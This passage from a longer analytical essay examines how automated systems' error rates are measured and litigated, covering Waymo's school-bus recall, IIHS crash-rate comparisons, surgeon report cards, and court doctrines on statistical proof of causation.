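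If Wagner's test works that way, the two sides mostly agree about patterns. They still disagree about an isolated case of careless driving in an otherwise excellent fleet. The victim would have a claim under Koopman and Widen's computer-driver rule but no design claim under Wagner's test.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around it. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the taxi came from a side street, passed in front of the bus close to students getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm.

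NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after learning of that incident from the media. Because Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July and were adding about two million a week, the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, although it had only one case on file.

Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta schools recorded six, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the taxi stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

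Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. This feature caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a taxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the taxi on. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in the rate of these events, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

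A fleet test based on past accidents would have found nothing wrong here until a taxi hit a child, because there were no accidents to count. The overall record also looked good. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reported that Waymo, when it announced the recall, said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Wagner's definition of a defect includes the probability of harm, so he could ask courts to estimate the accidents that the illegal passes were likely to cause. But without an injury, nobody had grounds to bring such a case. Koopman and Widen's negligence rule has the same gap, because it also requires a victim.

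Geistfeld's pre-market test would probably have missed the fault too. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles before the August release introduced it. Even a thorough test of the previous version would have produced reassuring results, but the cars no longer ran that version.

A later incident complicates the comparison with people. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the taxi's software then queried a remote assistant, a person Waymo employs to advise its cars, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered no, and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the stopped bus,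 four of them before the taxi did.

The taxi was not unusual compared with the traffic around it, and for a while it did better, but it was plainly in the wrong compared with a careful driver. A benchmark based on how people actually drive would make some allowance for a car that passes school buses, because people pass them too, whereas Koopman and Widen's benchmark would make none.

### How a recall deals with a pattern

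American regulators did not have to choose between these benchmarks. As Koopman and Widen explain, NHTSA can act against a car that meets every specific federal standard if the car poses an unreasonable risk. Relevant factors include how useful the product is, how many people the risk reaches, how likely and severe the harm is, and whether the maker could feasibly remove the danger. In practice, the agency applies this test to particular features and behaviours, generally after many complaints. The resulting recall report identifies a behaviour, its cause and a remedy. It does not need to include a finding that the car is worse than a human driver overall, or that anyone was negligent on a given day.

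Waymo's recall shows that the average matters little in this process. The company's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided to recall the software. Waymo also believed its November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). NHTSA kept demanding details.

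The filing lists 3,067 vehicles, an estimated 100% of which had the defect, although police had issued only 12 citations. These figures are consistent because every car ran the faulty software, but few met a school bus in circumstances that triggered the fault. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 14 million miles between the first citation and the last, or less than one citation per million miles. That rate offers little reassurance because most of those miles involved no stopped school bus. The relevant exposure is the number of encounters with stopped buses, which the filing doesn't give.

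In an ordinary recall, owners get a letter and take their cars to a garage. Waymo owned every car and had already updated them all, so it sent no letters and the recall did not change how the cars drove. NHTSA nevertheless asked Waymo on 24 November, a week after the update was complete, whether it planned to file a recall. A recall puts the fault and the promised remedy on the public record, and the agency can later check whether the remedy worked.

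Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November after the update, according to Axios. By mid-January the district had confirmed 24 violations in all, as Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006), an inquiry into whether an earlier recall fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and could lead to a new or wider recall. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's notice, which states that "a majority" of the known incidents happened after 17 November 2025. The agency kept the total confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

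The update may have fixed the fault described in the recall even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and roughly 36 school weeks passed between then and the query. If the cars met the same number of buses each week and the agency's count ran up to November, most incidents would fall after the fix even if their weekly rate had dropped by 70%. Some taxis may also have kept passing buses for other reasons. The January incident, for example, followed a remote assistant's mistake, which the November update was not written to prevent. NHTSA plans to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

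Waymo has since recalled its software over other patterns. In May 2026 it reported that its cars might slow down but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). In June it filed another recall over freeway construction zones (NHTSA, 2026). The company had restricted freeway driving until it could find the causes, which reduced the danger before a repair was available.

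Recalls don't compensate anyone, and they require someone to identify what the cars are doing wrong. Koopman and Widen think NHTSA would have to expand its traditional approach dramatically to ban a whole vehicle because of its overall crash rate. A fleet that drove slightly worse than people in every situation, for example by braking a little late and driving a little too close to cyclists, might therefore cause hundreds of extra crashes without giving the agency a particular behaviour to cite in a recall report. Wagner's test would catch that fleet if someone could measure the difference.

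## How an error rate is measured, compared and gamed

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by American car insurers, tried to measure that difference for driverless taxis. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same four urban areas. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile. The result depends much more on what the researchers counted as a crash than on chance.

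### From 977 incidents to 64 crashes

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 reports on cars built to drive without human supervision. Many were repeats, partly because General Motors and its now-closed robotaxi company, Cruise, each filed a report on every Cruise crash. Removing the repeats left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped 239 because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving it, or the event was too minor to call a crash, such as a parking-gate arm hitting the car. They dropped two more that had no usable description, which left 736.

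Most of these were still too minor to compare with human crashes. Drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that injure someone or do more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those, while the companies in this period had to report almost any contact. So the researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They decided that a person would have reported a crash if an airbag had gone off, but probably not if somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

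They answered yes for 80 incidents, maybe for 79 and no for 577. They kept both the yeses and the maybes, which gave 159 crashes, 89 of them involving Waymo. In 64 of those 89, the Waymo had no human driver.

Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles without a driver, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 901,525 crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Both figures exclude freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use. Waymo's crash rate was therefore 0.32 times the human rate.

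The reported 95% confidence interval for that ratio is 0.25 to 0.40. If the 50 million miles were repeated many times, intervals calculated this way would contain the true ratio 95% of the time. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the count of 64. A count of rare, independent events typically varies by about its square root, which here is 8, or one-eighth of the total. The interval extends about twice that far, or roughly a quarter of 0.32, in each direction.

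That interval accounts only for chance, not for the choice of which incidents to count as crashes. Counting only the definite yeses would have given Waymo 25 crashes and a ratio of about 0.12. If all 372 driverless Waymo incidents among the 736 had been counted, the ratio would have been about 1.8, making Waymo look nearly twice as bad as human drivers. That second comparison would be clearly unfair, because people don't call the police about most scrapes. Counting the maybes as crashes was a cautious choice between these extremes. As a partial check, the reports mention police involvement in 68% of the yeses, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the noes.

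Waymo corrects for the mismatch by raising the human figure instead. It counts all its own crashes in which anyone reports an injury, and adjusts the human benchmark for the 32% of injury crashes that are thought to go unreported. Over 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, it had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%. The two methods have different weaknesses but reach similar results, which is reassuring, although both rely on Waymo's own crash reports and mileage.

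These are crash rates rather than error rates, because they include crashes caused by other people's mistakes. Teoh and colleagues thought a Waymo was, or might have been, the main contributor to only 10 of the 64 Waymo crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 later crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

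A crash rate can also miss a machine's mistakes. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways strayed onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a lane. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, but nothing touched the Waymo. Waymo's comparison leaves out such crashes because police records don't list untouched vehicles either. That keeps the comparison fair, but it means a car could cause crashes around it without worsening its record.

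### Miles with nobody inside

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, partly because some of the Waymos were empty and had no occupants to injure. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, and 25 of those 31 (81%) damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes (55%) involving occupied Waymos. If crashes with empty Waymos had injured people as often as those with occupied ones, the reduction would have been about 74%, though this is a rough guess because there were so few crashes.

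Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle are also down by 82%. So the empty seats can explain only a small part of the improvement.

Empty miles also affect how exposure should be measured. They take no passengers anywhere, so crashes could instead be counted per mile with a passenger. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its 1.28 crashes per million miles would become 2.56 by this measure, which would still be below the human figure, but by much less. Human taxis also drive empty, so a fair comparison would need their mileage too, which no public source gives.

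Robotaxis could also add to traffic. Waymo replies that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before crashes rose overall. This understates Waymo's case, because at 18% of the human injury-crash rate, its cars could drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes rose. But a robotaxi ride that replaces a walk or a train journey takes no human driver off the road, so it adds some risk however well the car drives.

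### Two crashes in Austin

The overall ratio combines four areas with very different amounts of driving. The ranges in this table come from applying the standard method for small counts to the figures Teoh and colleagues published.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles (95% range) | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 (0.75–1.56) | 4.63 |
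| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 (1.01–2.30) | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 (0.43–2.53) | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.555 | 3.60 (0.44–13.0) | 3.48 |

In the early Austin data, Waymo appears slightly worse than people, but its rate is based on only two crashes. One fewer would have put the rate at 1.8, and one more at 5.4. Two crashes are consistent with a true rate as low as 0.4, far better than people, or as high as 13, far worse. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark there, so the early result was probably bad luck.

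A fleet can also look safer than it is when the crashes being counted are rare. Waymo (2026) announced that it had no crashes causing serious or fatal injuries in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where a typical driver would have had about 1.2. But a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 30% chance of having none over that distance. Waymo claimed statistical significance in Atlanta only for airbag and injury crashes, which were common enough to support the claim.

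Any check for risk transfer to a particular group has the same problem. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but this rested on three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Waymo's longer record is more informative, with 9 crashes that injured cyclists where the benchmark implies 65, and 7 that injured pedestrians where it implies 93. That is good evidence against a transfer of risk to either group as a whole, but it can't rule out a problem in a narrower group, such as children near school buses. Someone who checks twenty groups should also expect about one to look unusually good or bad by chance.

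### How many miles without a death?

When a harm has not happened at all, statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After n miles without the harm, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n per mile. This is because, if the true rate is r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without the harm is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is 3.

The United States had roughly one road death per 74 million miles driven in 2021 and 2022. To show with 95% confidence that it does better, a self-driving fleet would need to drive three times that distance, or 222 million miles, without a death. The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation. They used an older rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that this rate requires 275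 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

Waymo's 271 million miles exceed 222 million, but they included fatal crashes. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), an injury lawyer's review of the records, lists three fatal crashes involving Waymos through August 2026. The first was a pile-up in San Francisco in January 2025. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo and a second vehicle then hit him. In Dallas in August 2026, according to the police, an SUV struck a pedestrian and threw him against an empty Waymo in the opposite lane. No investigation has established that a Waymo caused any of these deaths, but involvement rates for both human and automated drivers count crashes regardless of fault.

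Two of the three deaths happened before the end of June, when the mileage count stops. With two deaths, the 3 in the rule becomes about 6.3, so Waymo would have needed about 466 million miles to pass the same test. With the third, from the Dallas crash, it would need about 574 million.

The answer also depends on the unit. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes the road-safety researcher Matthew Raifman, who divided the 127 million miles Waymo had driven by then by its two fatal crashes. The result was one fatal crash per 64 million miles, worse than the American average of about one death per 80 million. By June 2026, the same calculation gave one per 136 million, much better than average. Two fatal crashes are far too few to support either conclusion.

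Raifman also mixes units, comparing vehicles in fatal crashes with people killed. A two-car collision that kills one person counts as two vehicles but one death. Teoh and colleagues counted vehicles for human drivers too, and their figures work out to one vehicle in a fatal crash per 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six vehicles in fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, and Waymo had two. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. This is decent evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes, but it falls just short of the usual 5% standard. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone, and Koopman told Zipper that a clear comparison would take about two billion miles.

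The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* relies instead on serious injuries, which are more common. By Waymo's latest figures, its cars had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while the benchmark implies 58. Luck cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. The two articles disagree mostly about which harm to count, although their titles contradict each other.

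### Which human driver?

All these comparisons use the average driver as the benchmark rather than Koopman's careful one. Teoh and colleagues consider this legitimate but warn that beating the average driver does not make a car "safe". Waymo defends the benchmark as the right way to measure the technology's effect on current roads. Waymo has also looked into using unimpaired drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

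If, to use made-up figures, impaired drivers covered 2% of the miles and had 25% of the crashes, everyone else's rate would be 3.11 per million miles instead of 4.06, and Waymo's reduction would shrink from 68% to 59%. A careful driver's rate would be lower still, but no database records how carefully people were driving on the days they didn't crash. To use a careful driver as the standard, researchers have to reconstruct individual crashes, as Waymo did in Santa Monica, and argue about what a careful person would have done.

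The choice of roads can matter even more. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles across the whole San Francisco urban area, which includes Oakland. Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71. The allowance for unreported crashes explains some of the difference. Most of the rest presumably comes from Waymo weighting its benchmark towards the places where its cars drive, which tend to be dense and crash-prone. Waymo's injury-crash rate in San Francisco was about 76% below the human rate on the IIHS figures, and is 90% below it on Waymo's own.

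Waymo's weighting makes sense, because a taxi that drives downtown all day should not be compared with people driving on quiet suburban streets. Waymo also publishes the data others need to check the method. But a company that chooses its own benchmark can choose a favourable one, and here the choice changes the benchmark by a factor of five.

### New software, shared failures

In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman objects that adding up miles over the years assumes no software update ever introduces a defect. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo pools data from its releases because smaller samples give weaker results, and notes that researchers have long pooled different carmakers' versions of automatic braking.

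Resetting the mile count with each software release would make some questions impossible to answer. Waymo drives a little over 4 million miles a week, so a single release would need about a year to cover 222 million miles, and the company would have replaced it long before then. But if miles are pooled across releases, years of good driving can hide a new problem, such as the illegal school-bus passes that Waymo traced to a software release in its recall filing. Most of the code usually survives an update, so old miles are still evidence about the new version. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion among safety engineers, treats the assumption that nothing has changed as a best case, so a safety claim that fails even under that assumption is certainly too optimistic. The contributor also prefers to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already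 had from their design work and tests.

The square-root rule assumes that crashes are independent, so it gives intervals that are too narrow when several crashes share a cause. If Waymo's 64 crashes had come in 16 groups of four, with one cause per group, the study would in effect contain 16 events, and the interval would widen from 0.25–0.40 to roughly 0.2–0.5.

A fault that hasn't happened yet is worse, because it isn't in the data. At its present rates, Waymo has about 140 injury crashes a year, so one faulty update that caused 200 in an afternoon would more than double the annual total. Cars in the same fleet have already failed together on a smaller scale. Many Waymos froze in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025 and blocked major intersections. Understanding AI reports that in April 2026 cars run by the Chinese company Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some on freeways,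 and several crashes seem to have followed.

For such failures, the relevant exposure is the number of updates, power cuts and network faults a fleet has been through. If a company has released 50 versions without a fleet-wide disaster, by the rule of three it can be 95% confident only that the risk per release is below 6%, even if its fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles.

### What surgeons did about their death rates

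A rate can also change because the people it measures respond to it. Suppose a heart surgeon operates on 90 patients who each have a 2% risk of dying and 10 who each have a 20% risk. The expected death rate is 3.8%. If the surgeon turns away the ten high-risk patients, the expected rate falls to 2% with no gain in skill. Those ten patients then have to find another surgeon or go without surgery.

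New York State began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether these report cards changed who got surgery. They used records from 1987 to 1994 on elderly patients in Medicare, the American public insurance programme, to compare changes in the two states with changes elsewhere. They measured how sick patients had been by the hospital care the patients had needed in the year before.

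One study compared bypass patients, whom surgeons can choose, with everyone admitted for a heart attack, whom hospitals mostly can't. In states with report cards, bypass patients became healthier by roughly 4% to 5% relative to those elsewhere, while heart-attack patients did not. Heart-attack patients also became more likely to have a bypass, by between 0.6 and 0.9 percentage points, but the extra operations went to the healthier ones. Hospitals and patients became better matched, but costs rose, and sicker patients in particular did worse. The study concluded that, at least in the short run, the report cards had done more harm than good.

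The usual answer to this problem is risk adjustment, which New York had used from the start. Its statisticians used age, heart function and other illnesses to predict each patient's chance of dying, and added up these chances to get a surgeon's expected deaths. They divided the surgeon's actual deaths by the expected deaths and multiplied the result by the state's average death rate. With perfect predictions, the surgeon in the example would gain nothing by refusing the ten patients, because expected deaths would fall as much as actual deaths.

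Real predictions are imperfect, partly because a surgeon may see that a patient is frail in a way the form doesn't capture. Hospitals also fill in the forms themselves. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that the share of New York bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from about 7% to 17% in two years. Some of that may have been better record-keeping, but each extra diagnosis raised the number of deaths expected, which made the surgeon look better.

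Peterson and colleagues were more positive about the report cards. Their 1998 paper in the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* found that deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% among elderly New Yorkers between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally, and saw no sign that patients were losing access to surgery. But a death rate among people who had the operation leaves out anyone who was refused it. Dranove and colleagues' design is stronger on this point because it follows everyone with a heart attack, including those who never had surgery.

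Later studies suggest that the incentive did not go away. Joynt and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2012) studied a less invasive way of opening blocked arteries. In states that published death rates for the procedure, 37.7% of elderly heart-attack patients received it, compared with 42.7% in comparison states, though overall death rates were about the same. It is therefore unclear whether doctors were withholding useful care or skipping procedures that would have done little good. New York eventually stopped counting patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood and who often die whatever the doctor does. McCabe and colleagues (*JAMA Cardiology*, 2016) found that doctors then treated more of them. The exclusion removed a reason to refuse these patients, but it also meant that the published rate no longer covered their care.

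A robotaxi company can refuse to drive on certain streets or in storms, much as a surgeon can turn down patients. It often should refuse if its cars can't handle those conditions, but that leaves the hardest driving to people, whose crash rate will look worse by comparison. A company could also lower its own crash rate by adding easy miles. Ten million extra miles on quiet roads, with two crashes, would cut Waymo's rate from 1.28 to 1.10 without making any trip safer.

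Adjusting for location helps here too. At the human crash rates in each of the four urban areas, people would have had about 192 crashes over Waymo's miles. Waymo had 64, or 67% fewer. The unadjusted reduction is almost the same, so the mix of cities did not make Waymo's result look better. Waymo's finer weighting by neighbourhood would correct for most padding with miles on quiet streets, but not for padding with miles at quiet times of day, because the human mileage data come only as annual averages.

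### Missing miles and blacked-out reports

New York knew how many operations each surgeon performed, but hardly anyone knows how far American robotaxis from companies other than Waymo have driven. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not miles driven, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that only Waymo volunteers the figure. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars but could not calculate a rate, so Cruise's crash rate may have been much higher than Waymo's or about the same.

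The crash reports also have gaps. Companies had redacted parts of nearly all the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read, and had blacked out some completely. Tesla withholds almost everything important, including the account of what happened, according to Understanding AI. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how serious Tesla's crashes were or who caused them. In China, where Apollo Go says it has driven more than 118 million miles without a driver, the government publishes no crash data.

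Even complete reports can mislead if the reporting rules change. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting minor damage. That brought the data closer to police records, but the drop in raw counts after the change may not reflect better driving.

Because remote staff help the cars, the figures reflect the performance of both. Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, argues that a company cannot claim its car is safe without disclosing how much human help it gets. The combined record may be enough for a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, but it is less useful for predicting what would happen if a company doubled the number of cars without doubling the number of helpers.

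Teoh and colleagues call their method unsustainable because three people cannot keep reading every report as fleets grow. They want NHTSA to require monthly mileage reports for each location, showing whether a human was supervising, and to record injuries on the same scale the police use. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously. Waymo supports better reporting, and the industry's trade association has proposed a national data repository, but as of July 2026 the legislation was stalled in Congress.

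## How courts move between group statistics and single cases

Even a well-measured error rate describes a group, while a patient who sues has to show that a claim about one scan is more than 50% likely to be true. Courts faced this difficulty long before machine learning, mostly in claims by people who had fallen ill after taking a drug or breathing in a chemical.

### The doubling rule

Epidemiologists measure a drug's effect by its relative risk (RR), the rate of a disease among people who took the drug divided by the rate among similar people who did not. If 30 in every 10,000 people who take a drug develop a disease, compared with 10 in every 10,000 who don't, the relative risk is 3. About 10 of the 30 would have fallen ill anyway and the drug caused the other 20 cases, so the chance that the drug caused any one patient's illness is 67%. The general formula for this probability of causation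 is (RR − 1) / RR.

A relative risk of 1.5 gives a 33% probability that the drug caused a claimant's injury, and a relative risk of 2 gives 50%. To win on statistics alone, a claimant therefore needs to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied this rule in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* and rejected claims that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had caused two children's birth defects. Some courts accept a smaller relative risk if the claimant adds personal evidence, such as the absence of any other likely cause.

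The formula works only if the drug never protects anyone, so it fails for the scan reader. The machine misses 60 cancers where human readers miss 100, which is a relative risk of 0.6, and the formula gives minus 67%. A court would have to read that as zero. Yet human readers would have caught 25 of those 60 cancers, so the true figure for each of the 60 patients is 42%. The total rates don't show these 25 harmed patients because the machine also catches 65 cancers that human readers would have missed. A court that applied the doubling rule to the total rates would never find that a better-than-human machine had injured anyone.

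### Sixty patients with the same odds

At 42%, all 60 patients lose their cases if nobody can tell which 25 a human reader would have helped. At the earlier figure of $200,000 per missed cancer, the machine causes $5 million of new harm and its maker pays nothing. This happens every year until the odds change.

Now suppose human readers would have caught 31 of the 60. Each patient then has a 52% chance of being one of those 31. If the court also finds that replacing the readers was careless, the maker owes all 60 patients a total of $12 million, although the replacement caused $6.2 million of harm. With six fewer patients harmed by the replacement, the maker would owe nothing.

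This matters less when many different doctors make the mistakes. Some patients will have a 70% chance and recover full damages, others will have a 30% chance and recover nothing, and the total may come out roughly right. But a widely used model can produce the same odds over and over, so the errors in compensation all favour one side. The legal scholar Saul Levmore examined this problem in 1990, calling it "recurring wrongs".

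One remedy is proportional liability, under which the maker pays each patient 42% of the loss, or about $83,000. The total is then the correct $5 million if everyone sues, and the maker has the right incentive to reduce the number of newly harmed people. But every individual gets the wrong amount. The 25 newly harmed patients each receive about $117,000 too little, and the other 35 each receive about $83,000 for cancers that human readers would have missed too.

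Better information can divide the patients into groups with different odds. Suppose 20 of the 60 scans came from one brand of scanner, and 15 of the 25 newly harmed patients are among those 20. Each of the 20 then has a 75% chance of being one of the newly harmed, and each of the other 40 has a 25% chance. The 20 would win in full and the 40 would lose. The maker would pay $4 million, which is much closer to the harm done. However, sorting the same patients by age or hospital would give different odds and different winners. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups, each with its own rate, and a court can't tell from the rates alone which group it should use.

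### Lost chances and shared markets

Courts in some American states already award damages for a lost chance of survival in medical cases. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a delayed diagnosis of lung cancer had cut a man's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died anyway, so an ordinary claim for his death would have failed, but Washington's Supreme Court let his family's case proceed. Massachusetts adopted a similar rule in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), after a doctor failed to detect a man's stomach cancer. The jury valued his death at $875,000 and put his lost chance of survival at 37.5%, so the award for that lost chance was $328,125. Britain's highest court rejected a similar claim by three votes to two in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where a doctor had dismissed a cancerous lump as harmless and the patient's chance of long-term survival had fallen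 from 42% to 25%.

This doctrine fits the scan reader less well than it seems to. The doctors in those cases worsened their patients' chances, whereas replacing the human readers raised every patient's chance of detection from 90% to 94%, as far as anyone could tell beforehand. The 42% applies only to the patients whose cancers the machine missed, and they could be identified only afterwards. A court could call this a lost chance, but it would be awarding damages for a change that seemed to benefit every patient when the hospital made it. The claim would be stronger for patients scanned on a brand that the developer knew caused trouble, because their chances did fall.

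Judith Sindell developed tumours after her mother took DES, a synthetic hormone sold to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and she could not show which one had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market and to collect from each according to its share. A company with 10% of sales would pay about 10% of the damages in every such case. If it had caused about 10% of the injuries, its total payments would roughly match the harm it had caused.

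Market-share liability sets the right total for each company without underpaying the victims, because DES injured every one of them. The scan case has one known maker, which left most of the 60 patients no worse off. Courts have been more willing to divide liability among companies that all sold a harmful product than to divide an award among people who may not all be victims.

### The blue bus

Courts sometimes reject statistical evidence even when it puts the probability well above 50%. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a woman's car into a parked vehicle at night. She could not identify the bus, but only one company had a licence to run a route along that street. The highest court in Massachusetts held that this was not enough evidence against the company. Philosophers have since turned the case into a puzzle in which a bus hits someone on a dark road, and the only evidence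 is that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in town. Most people think the company should not have to pay, but they would accept an eyewitness who said the bus was blue, even if such witnesses are right only 80% of the time.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the eyewitness's evidence has the right causal connection to the accident, since the colour of the bus helps explain what the witness says, while the market share has no such connection. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher made the related point in 2012 that if a red bus had caused the accident, the witness would probably have said so, but the Blue Bus Company would still run 80% of the buses. They also raised the practical worry that a company that pays because of its market share gains little by driving carefully, and that its rivals, with 20% of the buses, would never pay.

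The usual reply is that all evidence is probabilistic. Juries convict people on DNA matches whose weight depends on statistics about how rare a genetic profile is, and eyewitness testimony is only as reliable as witnesses are in similar conditions. Refusing to use numbers still leaves a risk of error, and in the scan case the error then always falls on the patients. The incentive worry is also weaker in the scan case, because the developer can lower the 42% by fixing the product's blind spot.

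Thomson's objection has more force, but hospitals could partly answer it. Nobody disputes that the machine missed these tumours, and an engineer can check by running the same model on the same scan again, but we don't know whether a person would have found them. The hospital could give each of the 60 scans to ten radiologists, mixed in with ordinary scans so they don't know which ones led to a lawsuit. The patient has a strong claim if eight of the ten find the tumour and a weak one if only one does. At $20 a reading, with ten ordinary scans added for each disputed one, this would cost $132,000, which is little compared with $5 million of harm. The result is still a frequency, but it is about one patient's scan and would have been different if the tumour had been invisible.

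### McCleskey's sentence

The US Supreme Court faced a harder version of the problem in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). Warren McCleskey, a Black man, had been sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer. His lawyers relied on a study by David Baldus and colleagues of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases. After adjusting for 39 non-racial factors, the study found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white.

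The Court upheld McCleskey's death sentence by five votes to four, and Georgia executed him in 1991. The Court assumed that the study was statistically sound but held that McCleskey had to prove that the people who decided his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. The study's odds ratio of 4.3, treated as a relative risk, would give a probability of causation of 77%. That figure is rough, because odds ratios overstate relative risk when an outcome is common, but the size of the number did not decide the case.

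In McCleskey v. Kemp, the Supreme Court reasoned in part that a different jury decides each case, so a pattern across many juries reveals little about any one of them. That argument does not apply to a learned model, which uses the same parameters for everyone. Analysts can also change one detail in a file, such as an address that tends to indicate race, and see whether the output changes. But McCleskey had to prove discriminatory purpose, and no test of a model's outputs can show that its developers intended to discriminate.

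### When the wrong is in the totals

Under the doctrine of disparate impact, American employment law can hold an employer liable without proof that it intended to discriminate. Duke Power, a North Carolina company, required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to the doctrine, recounts that neither requirement was significantly related to performing the jobs and that both excluded Black applicants disproportionately. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 was aimed at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

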